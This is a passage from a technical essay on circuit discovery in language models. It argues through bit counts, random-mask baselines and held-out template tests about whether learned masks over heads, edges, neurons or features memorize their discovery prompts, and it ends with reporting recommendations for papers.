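Williams and colleagues also found that two training runs on the same random weights usually kept the same units. Repeated searches can therefore produce the same mechanism even when the unmasked network never had it, so stability across seeds is not evidence that the mask found the mechanism rather than assembled it.

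A mask over 144 heads can produce far fewer new circuits than these masks could. But failing on one new task doesn't show that it couldn't produce a circuit for another, and the new task may be harder than the real one.

### Random masks of the same size

Comparing a learned mask with random ones requires no further fitting. The experimenter draws, say, 1,000 random masks that keep the same number of units, runs each on the prompts, and counts how many do as well as the learned mask. If 1 in 50 does, trial and error could have found such a mask with about 5.6 bits of information from the prompts, however many bits the mask takes to specify. If none of the 1,000 does, trial and error would probably have needed at least 8 bits.

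Shi and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into a formal test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They build each random circuit by adding random paths from the network's input to its output until the circuit has the required number of edges. This makes it a harder baseline than edges chosen at random, many of which would be dead because they aren't on a complete path. The test checks whether the candidate circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of such circuits. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, the candidate must be more faithful than at least 96 of them to pass.

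The test was applied to circuits that other researchers had found by hand. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the full model. Two circuits from small transformers passed against random circuits with 30% as many edges as the full model. One was for induction and the other for Docstring, a task in which the network completes a list of arguments in a Python function's documentation. Larger random circuits are harder to beat, partly because more of them contain the entire circuit being tested.

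A companion test compares the damage from removing the candidate circuit with that from removing a random circuit of the same size. For all four candidates, removal did significantly more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the network. The Docstring circuit failed the test when the random circuits could include its own edges.

In the removal test with counterfactual ablation, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

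The same study found that removing about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit, or about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, left faithfulness almost unchanged. A mask-bit count that includes these surplus edges will overstate how much information the behaviour requires.

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, later applied the sufficiency test to attention-head circuits found by their own method. They required a circuit to beat 80% of random circuits instead of 90%. Their IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed against random circuits of up to about 60% of the model's size, and their Docstring circuit passed at up to about 80%. They describe the circuits as "80% more faithful" than random ones, but the 80% is the share of random circuits beaten, not the size of the difference.

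Shi and colleagues repeated the random sampling ten times. If that means ten random circuits of each size, the evidence is weak. A candidate that beats exactly 80% of random circuits would win all ten comparisons 11% of the time, so even winning all ten wouldn't reach the 5% significance level they used.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a removal control for a circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things. Removing the 20 top-ranked edges reduced GPT-2's accuracy to 2%. Removing each of two comparison sets instead left accuracy at 87% and 93%. Results on three larger models were similar.

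Passing these tests is very weak evidence that a mask hasn't memorized the answers. The experimenter draws random masks without looking at the answers, whereas the optimizer chooses among all 2^94.6 head masks by how well they fit. A mask that had memorized every discovery answer would easily beat 100 random masks on the discovery prompts. A fairer comparison is with a mask that the same search has fitted to random answers or to a reset network. Random masks are more useful for detecting tasks that are too easy, because many of them perform well on such tasks.

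### Prompts from new templates

Held-out prompts from the same generator can share shortcuts and repeated cases with the discovery prompts. Holding out whole templates removes some of that overlap. An experimenter could fit the mask on ten of the 15 IOI sentence patterns and test it on the other five, using pairs of names that never appear together in the discovery prompts, in either order. The test should also include fresh prompts from the original ten patterns. The full network has to perform the task on the five held-out patterns, or there is no behaviour for the mask to reproduce.

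A mask that fails on fresh prompts from the old templates may have memorized the prompts used to find it. If it passes on those prompts but fails on new templates, it has learned something general, but that may be a shortcut or a mechanism the network uses only for certain wordings.

Rai and colleagues provide the most extensive results of this kind. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter but not the rule that gives the answer. For instance, one IOI variant has three people instead of two, and another replaces names with single letters. For each variant, they found a circuit with EAP-IG on 600 prompts and held out 200 for testing. They counted a failure when one variant's circuit was less faithful on a second variant than the second variant's own circuit was, by more than sampling noise could explain.

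| Task | Both circuits transferred | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box and asks about one of them. Across three models, fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. Circuits in the pairs that transferred in neither direction also shared fewer edges, with a median overlap of 0.45 compared with about 0.55 for the other pairs.

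Memorized answers don't seem to explain these failures, because the circuits came from attribution rankings rather than an optimizer fitting a mask, and sequence completion transferred perfectly in every model. Rai and colleagues take the failures as evidence that a network can use different mechanisms for different versions of a task. When only one of two circuits transfers, its mechanism may include the other's, or the two may partly overlap.

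Fitting the mask on a mixture of templates would improve its score on all of them, but it could also hide the problem. When Rai and colleagues found circuits on mixtures of two tasks, 88% to 99% of the edges also appeared in at least one of the circuits for the separate tasks. In an equal mixture of addition and entity binding, 28% of the edges belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the entity-binding circuit. So a combined circuit can be faithful to both tasks without being a single mechanism.

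A smaller change is to keep the templates and replace only the names. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that EAP circuits for IOI changed with the names, even though the method has no random seed. This could mean that the circuits store answers for particular names, but the change could also come from edges with scores near the cutoff. Testing each circuit on the other's names would help distinguish these explanations. In the animacy study, circuits from three runs with different seeds and different discovery prompts overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0.

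The score used on the new prompts can be misleading. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits with the same number of units. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts by the KL divergence from the full network, then checked on 100 other prompts how often each circuit gave the full network's answer or, for Greater-Than, a valid year. Among circuits from four search methods, including one that learns edge masks, the more faithful circuit did worse on the second test in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

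The reversals also occurred without any search. Geng and colleagues took known circuits, swapped some of their edges for random others and compared the results. When the replacement values came from other prompts, the worse circuit scored better on faithfulness in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs, depending on the task. With zero ablation on Greater-Than, the worse circuit scored better in 53.4% of pairs, and it was on average 26 points less accurate.

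Some reversals are too small to matter. Between the IOI reference circuit and its edited versions, the average loss was 0.33 points, or one answer in 300. But across the four language-model tasks, 333 pairs of edited circuits showed losses of at least 5 points, even with replacement values from other prompts. The two scores also measure different things, since a small shift in probability can change which answer ranks first. A new-template test should therefore report both the mask's faithfulness and how often it gives the same answers as the full network.

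Geng and colleagues still compute both scores on a network with most of its units replaced. They argue that this changes the inputs to the remaining units, so a circuit may score well because it suits the replacement values. When they restored selected signals from the full network in 100 of the persistent reversals, the preference switched to the better circuit in 96. Testing on new prompts alone can't reveal this problem, because those tests use the same ablation.

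## Bit counts for published circuits

For most published circuits, the bit count can't rule out that the mask memorized its answers, because researchers usually choose among thousands of units and fit the mask on a few hundred prompts. A held-out test can still rule this out.

The circuits below come from five projects. Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small by hand, so it serves as a reference that wasn't fitted by an optimizer. Bhaskar and colleagues learned masks over edges, and Haider and colleagues learned masks as fine as individual neurons. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report posted online, describes masks over dictionary features in a Google language model. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained small transformers on Python code with up to 99.9% of the weights set to zero, and learned masks over their neurons and channels.

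The sizes and prompt counts in the table come from these works or follow from figures in them. The bit counts are calculated from those numbers and do not appear in any of the works.

| Circuit | Units N | Kept k | Mask bits | Discovery prompts | Label bits | Evidence beyond the fit | Memorized? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-found, IOI, heads | 144 | 26 | 95 | At least 500 | At least 500 | Three heads copy over 95% of names | No, by the count |
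| Edge mask, IOI, small set | 32,046 | 1,090 | 6,860 | 200 | 200 | KL 0.25 on test prompts | No, by the test |
| Edge mask, IOI, large set | 32,046 | 1,090 | 6,860 | 96,000 | 96,000 | KL 0.20 on test prompts | No, by the count |
| Edge mask, CodeLlama-13B, instructions | 3,872,820 | 1,041 | 13,840 | 3,840 | 3,840 | 79% accuracy; full network 82% | No, by the test |
| Edge mask, CodeLlama-13B, worked examples | 3,872,820 | 1,464 | 18,750 | 3,840 | 3,840 | 87% accuracy; full network 89% | No, by the test |
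| Node mask, IOI | 55,465 | 33,395 | 40,600 | 200 | 200 | Logit difference 3.20; full network 3.18 | No, by the test |
| Node mask, pronouns | 55,465 | 4,491 | 9,800 | 150 | 150 | Logit difference 2.62; full network 2.62 | No, by the test |
| Feature mask, Gemma 9B, verb agreement | Not stated | 55 | 780 to 940, if N is typical | Not stated | Unknown | Full network falls to chance without the 55 features | Undecided |
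| Weight-sparse model, bracket counting | About 180,000 | 7 | 110 | Not stated | 64 per batch | Circuit predicts errors of the full network | Unlikely |

The edge total for GPT-2 Small is also a calculation. It uses a rule that gives exactly the 3,872,820 edges of CodeLlama-13B, which has 40 layers with 40 attention heads each. Under this rule, the edges are the connections from every head and MLP block to every later one and to the output. Each head has three inputs (its query, key and value), and edges from the input embedding don't count. The rule gives 32,046 edges for GPT-2 Small. Including the embedding's edges would give 32,491, which changes the mask bits by less than 1%.

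Of the circuits in GPT-2 Small, only the hand-found one is small enough to pass easily on a few hundred prompts. Wang and colleagues also describe its 26 heads as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. Counting these pairs instead of heads raises N to about 2,360 and the circuit's size from 95 bits to about 200. The circuit still passes at 500 prompts, but only if it gets fewer than about 14% of them wrong, down from 25%. They also sorted the heads into seven classes, but this adds no bits because the classes don't change which heads stay on.

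### An edge mask that passes

Bhaskar and colleagues ran their IOI search on training sets of 200, 400 and 100,000 prompts, with the same sparsity each time. The count for the largest set goes as follows:

1. The network has 32,046 edges, and a sparsity of 96.6% leaves about 1,090 of them.
2. Naming 1,090 of 32,046 edges takes about 6,860 bits. The number of edges depended on the optimizer, so specifying it adds 15 bits.
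3. The search took 3,000 steps with 32 prompts each, so it used 96,000 of the 100,000 prompts, each of them once.
4. Each prompt has two candidate names, so the labels take up to 96,000 bits, 14 times as many as the mask.
5. The table for this experiment gives no error rate, but the mask passes at any rate below about 34%.
6. The masked network's KL divergence from the full network was 0.20. Bhaskar and colleagues say that choosing between the two names at random would give 0.69.

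The mask therefore can't have stored more than a small fraction of the answers. With 200 prompts, a mask of the same size has 34 times as many bits as the labels, so the count can't rule out memorization. But that mask's divergence was 0.25, only 0.05 higher than with 96,000 prompts. A mask that relied on stored answers should have done about as badly on the test prompts as a random choice. The difference could reflect a little memorization, or just the smaller sample.

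For edge masks, using more prompts is a more realistic way to pass the bit count than making the circuit sparser. With 200 two-choice prompts, an edge mask passes with a margin of ten bits only if it keeps 15 edges or fewer. Another of the paper's IOI circuits has a sparsity of 98.8% and still takes about 3,000 bits. The paper's sparsest pronoun circuit keeps about 67 edges and takes 690 bits, compared with 150 label bits, and it was right only 55% of the time. Using more prompts also added little search time in this case, from 2,756 seconds with 200 prompts to 3,042 with 100,000, because the number of steps stayed the same.

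Using each prompt once also means that every batch is new to the mask when the search draws it, so the surprisal of its labels before the update is nearly an online code. An experimenter who recorded this surprisal at each step would get a description length without running more searches. The recorded loss isn't enough because it measures the divergence from the full network.

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) describes a later method that uses attribution to select a promising part of the network and then learns an edge mask within it. This made the search 46% faster than the baselines. As with Khadka's shortlist, the selection shouldn't reduce N in the count if the attribution scores come from the discovery prompts.

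Bhaskar and colleagues also tested whether the edges in their circuits matter to the full network. They removed each edge in turn, once from the circuit and once from the full network, and measured the damage. Every edge important to the full network was also important to the circuit. Some other edges mattered slightly to the circuit but not at all to the full network. The researchers suggest that the full network may have backups for those edges that the circuit lacks, a difference they could not have found from the bit count.

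### The largest model

Bhaskar and colleagues had CodeLlama-13B evaluate Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They fitted one mask on prompts that began with an instruction and another on prompts that began with three worked examples. The masks take 3.6 and 4.9 times as many bits as the labels.

The two circuits share 653 edges, so describing the instruction mask would take about 7,200 bits instead of 13,840 if the worked-examples mask were already known. But Bhaskar and colleagues describe a single dataset, so the two searches probably used the same expressions, which would make the saving invalid. Even 7,200 bits would be nearly twice the number of bits in the labels.

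The conclusion therefore depends on accuracy. The instruction circuit was right 79.25% of the time, and the full network 82%. Bhaskar and colleagues set aside 3,070 test prompts, but every accuracy in their table is a multiple of 0.25%, which suggests they used only 400. If they used 400, the circuit's true accuracy is at least 73% with 95% confidence. A circuit that had only stored answers would be right about 50% of the time on new expressions, assuming true and false are about equally common.

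Each circuit also worked on the other's prompt format. The instruction circuit scored 74.5% with worked examples, and the worked-examples circuit scored 75.75% with instructions, so the masks didn't depend entirely on the wording around the expression. The optimizer also had little opportunity to memorize, because the search ran for 6,000 steps with one prompt per step and used each training prompt only once or twice.

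### A node mask that needs the test

Haider and colleagues trained a mask with 55,465 entries on 200 IOI prompts, going through the set 500 times. The mask is nested, so the count starts with whole blocks and then covers only the units inside blocks and heads that remain:

| Level | Entries left to choose from | Kept | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention blocks | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| MLP blocks | 12 | 12 | 0 |
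| Heads | 48 | 21 | 44 |
| Neurons in attention heads | 1,344 | 907 | 1,218 |
| Hidden neurons in MLP blocks | 36,864 | 24,564 | 33,857 |
| Output neurons in MLP blocks | 9,216 | 7,887 | 5,479 |

The total is about 40,600 bits, or 203 for every label bit. (The paper's summary table lists 12,300 hidden neurons as active for this task. The layer-by-layer table shows that 12,300 is the number removed.)

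Nearly all these bits come from the MLP neurons, where the mask keeps two thirds of the hidden units. The blocks and heads together take only 53 bits. To check whether the choice of neurons matters, one could switch every neuron in the kept blocks and heads back on and repeat the test. If the circuit still worked, 53 bits would be enough to describe it, and it would pass the count on 200 prompts with up to about 20% error. If it stopped working, the larger count would apply.

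Without that check, the answer has to come from the results on the 12,256 test prompts. On these, the masked network's logit for the right name was higher than its logit for the other name by an average of 3.20, compared with 3.18 for the full network. Memorizing the answers to 200 particular prompts would leave this average near zero on new ones, so memorization can't explain the result.

The test gives less clear evidence of how well the mask reproduces the full network. The KL divergence was 0.61, not far below the 0.69 that Bhaskar and colleagues associate with a random choice between the names. The mask seems to have preserved the preference between the two names but considerably changed the rest of the distribution. The share of correct answers would also have been useful.

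The pronoun mask is much smaller and keeps only three MLP blocks. Counting from the top down gives about 9,800 bits, compared with about 22,500 for a flat count over all 55,465 entries. The labels take at most 150 bits, so this mask fails too.

Its test set has only 378 prompts, but it is a good test of whether the mask merely memorized names. The prompts draw on the 1,000 most popular boys' names and the 1,000 most popular girls' names, so 150 training prompts can cover at most about 7.5% of the 2,000 entries. If the test names are an even sample, a mask that stored a pronoun for each training name and guessed for the rest would be right about 54% of the time. The masked network's average logit difference was 2.615, almost the same as the full network's 2.620.

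### Other targets and fewer templates

The label bits in the table are counted as if each answer were a choice between two options, but Bhaskar et al. and Haider et al. trained their masks to match the full network's probabilities.

Suppose, as before, that ten probabilities per prompt matter. The masks' test divergences can serve as the tolerance:

| Mask | Tolerance (KL) | Bits in the targets | Mask bits |
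|---|---|---|---|
| Edge mask, 200 prompts | 0.25 | 5,600 | 6,860 |
| Edge mask, 400 prompts | 0.22 | 11,500 | 6,860 |
| Node mask, 200 prompts | 0.61 | 4,300 | 40,600 |

Under this assumption, the edge mask fails narrowly at 200 prompts and passes at 400. But if only the balance between the two names matters, 400 prompts supply about 500 bits and the edge mask fails by a wide margin. The node mask fails under both assumptions. The tolerance should be the divergence on the discovery prompts. This may be lower than the test divergence, which would raise the target bits.

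For CodeLlama-13B, the instruction mask would pass only if each prompt supplied more than 3.6 bits. With two possible answers, the circuit's output would have to match the full network's to within a KL divergence of about 0.01. The circuit's answer differed from the full network's on 10% of prompts, so a match that close is unlikely.

Repetitive templates can change the conclusion in the opposite direction. The largest set has 96,000 IOI prompts made from 30 templates. If these are 15 wordings, each with the names in both orders, the count of 96,000 bits still holds. If all 30 had different wordings and each always put the answer in the same place, 30 bits would be enough to record whether the answer comes first or second in each template. The mask would then have over 200 times as many bits as the labels, and the count could no longer rule out a mask that had learned a position for each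 template. Detecting such a mask would require a test on new templates.

Bhaskar and colleagues also used a version of IOI with one template and 50 prompts in each of the training, validation and test sets. If the names always appear in the same order, the first-name shortcut works in all three sets, so neither the bit count nor the test could detect it.

### Feature masks in Gemma 9B

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers use these features because many of them each correspond to a single concept. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes masks over the features of four autoencoders, spaced about ten layers apart. The autoencoders add no bits to the count because training them doesn't require the task's answers.

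Every prompt in a task has the same structure, so the search learns a separate mask for each word position, which multiplies N by the number of positions. The post doesn't give the number of features per autoencoder, but 16,384 and 131,072 are common sizes. The verb-agreement prompts, such as "The carpenters that the dancers praise", have six words, so N would be about 393,000 or 3.1 million. Specifying which 55 features to keep would take about 780 or 940 bits, respectively, because an eightfold increase in features adds only 3 bits for each feature kept.

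The smallest circuit in the post has fewer than 20 features and recovers 95% of the full network's performance. With the same values of N, its mask would take at most 310 to 370 bits, so a few hundred varied prompts would be enough to pass. The post doesn't give the number of prompts or describe a held-out set.

The post does report experiments on the full network. Removing all 55 verb-agreement features from Gemma reduced its preference for the right verb to chance. In another task, the model predicts whether Python code that looks up a name in a dictionary will return a number or an error. The circuit relied on features that respond to any repeated word, which suggested that the model would fail if the name appeared in the dictionary as a value and not as a key. On the post's example, Gemma gave 66% probability to a number and 8% to the correct answer, an error. A mask that had memorized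 its answers would be unlikely to predict such a mistake, though this is a single example.

In the post's IOI circuit, each name needs its own feature in all four autoencoders to reach the output, and the circuit contained many such features. A mask fitted on one set of names would probably drop the features for other names and fail on them, even if it stored no answers. Neither "memorized" nor "general" describes such a mask well, because it would contain information about which names occurred in the prompts but not about which name was correct. Testing the mask on new sentences with familiar names, and then on new names, would distinguish this failure from memorized answers.

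### Circuits in weight-sparse models

Gao and colleagues place mask entries on everything that an attention or MLP block reads or writes, on each head's queries, keys and values, and on the MLP neurons. Most of their models have 8 layers and a width of 2,048. If the MLP blocks have the usual four neurons per unit of width, each layer has 22,528 entries and the whole model has about 180,000.

The bracket-counting circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. It has seven nodes, which take about 110 bits to name. A 12-node circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark would take nearly 190 bits. This second circuit uses a head in layer 10, so it belongs to a deeper model than the first.

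Besides fitting the mask, they adjusted the scale and offset of the final logits after pruning, and in the bracket circuit they also rescaled two nodes by hand. At 8 bits each, these four numbers would add 32 bits, almost a third of the mask's count. Their 256 tuning runs for each model and task add no bits.

Each batch contains 64 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair have opposite answers, so one bit determines both, and the batch's 128 prompts supply only 64 label bits. The bracket circuit would need about 150 different pairs to pass, roughly the number in two or three batches. The paper doesn't report how many different pairs the search used in total, but memorization seems unlikely with a mask this small.

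As with Gemma, the best evidence comes from predictions about the full network. The bracket circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that an extra open bracket in an earlier comment should make the network close too many brackets, and that a long list should dilute the signal and make the network close too few. The unpruned network made both mistakes. Tests like these are needed even when the bit count is low. The pronoun circuit in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* was also tiny, but it relied on a shortcut that the full network didn't have.

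### What a paper should report

Several rows of the table needed assumptions or detective work. A reader could redo the count without either if papers reported the following:

- **Units.** State what one mask entry switches, how many entries there are, and which parts of the network always stay on. If the mask differs by token position, say how many positions it covers.
- **Kept units.** Give the number kept at each level of a nested mask, and say whether the experimenter fixed it before the search.
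- **Prompts.** Give the number of different prompts the search used, not only the size of the file or batch. Include validation prompts that influenced any choice.
- **Repetition.** List the templates, the number of names or other fillers, and how often each answer occurs in each template. For IOI, this includes the order of the names.
- **Target and fit.** Say whether the mask had to match labels or probabilities. Report the loss and the error rate on the discovery prompts, with the candidate answers used for scoring.
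- **Other fitted values.** Mention trained output layers, rescaled units, adjusted logits and fractional gates, with the precision of each number.
- **Held-out results.** Report the same scores on fresh prompts, the number of prompts behind each score, and which templates and fillers were new.
- **Files.** Publish the final mask and the discovery prompts. With these and the network, anyone can calculate the two-part code in one pass.
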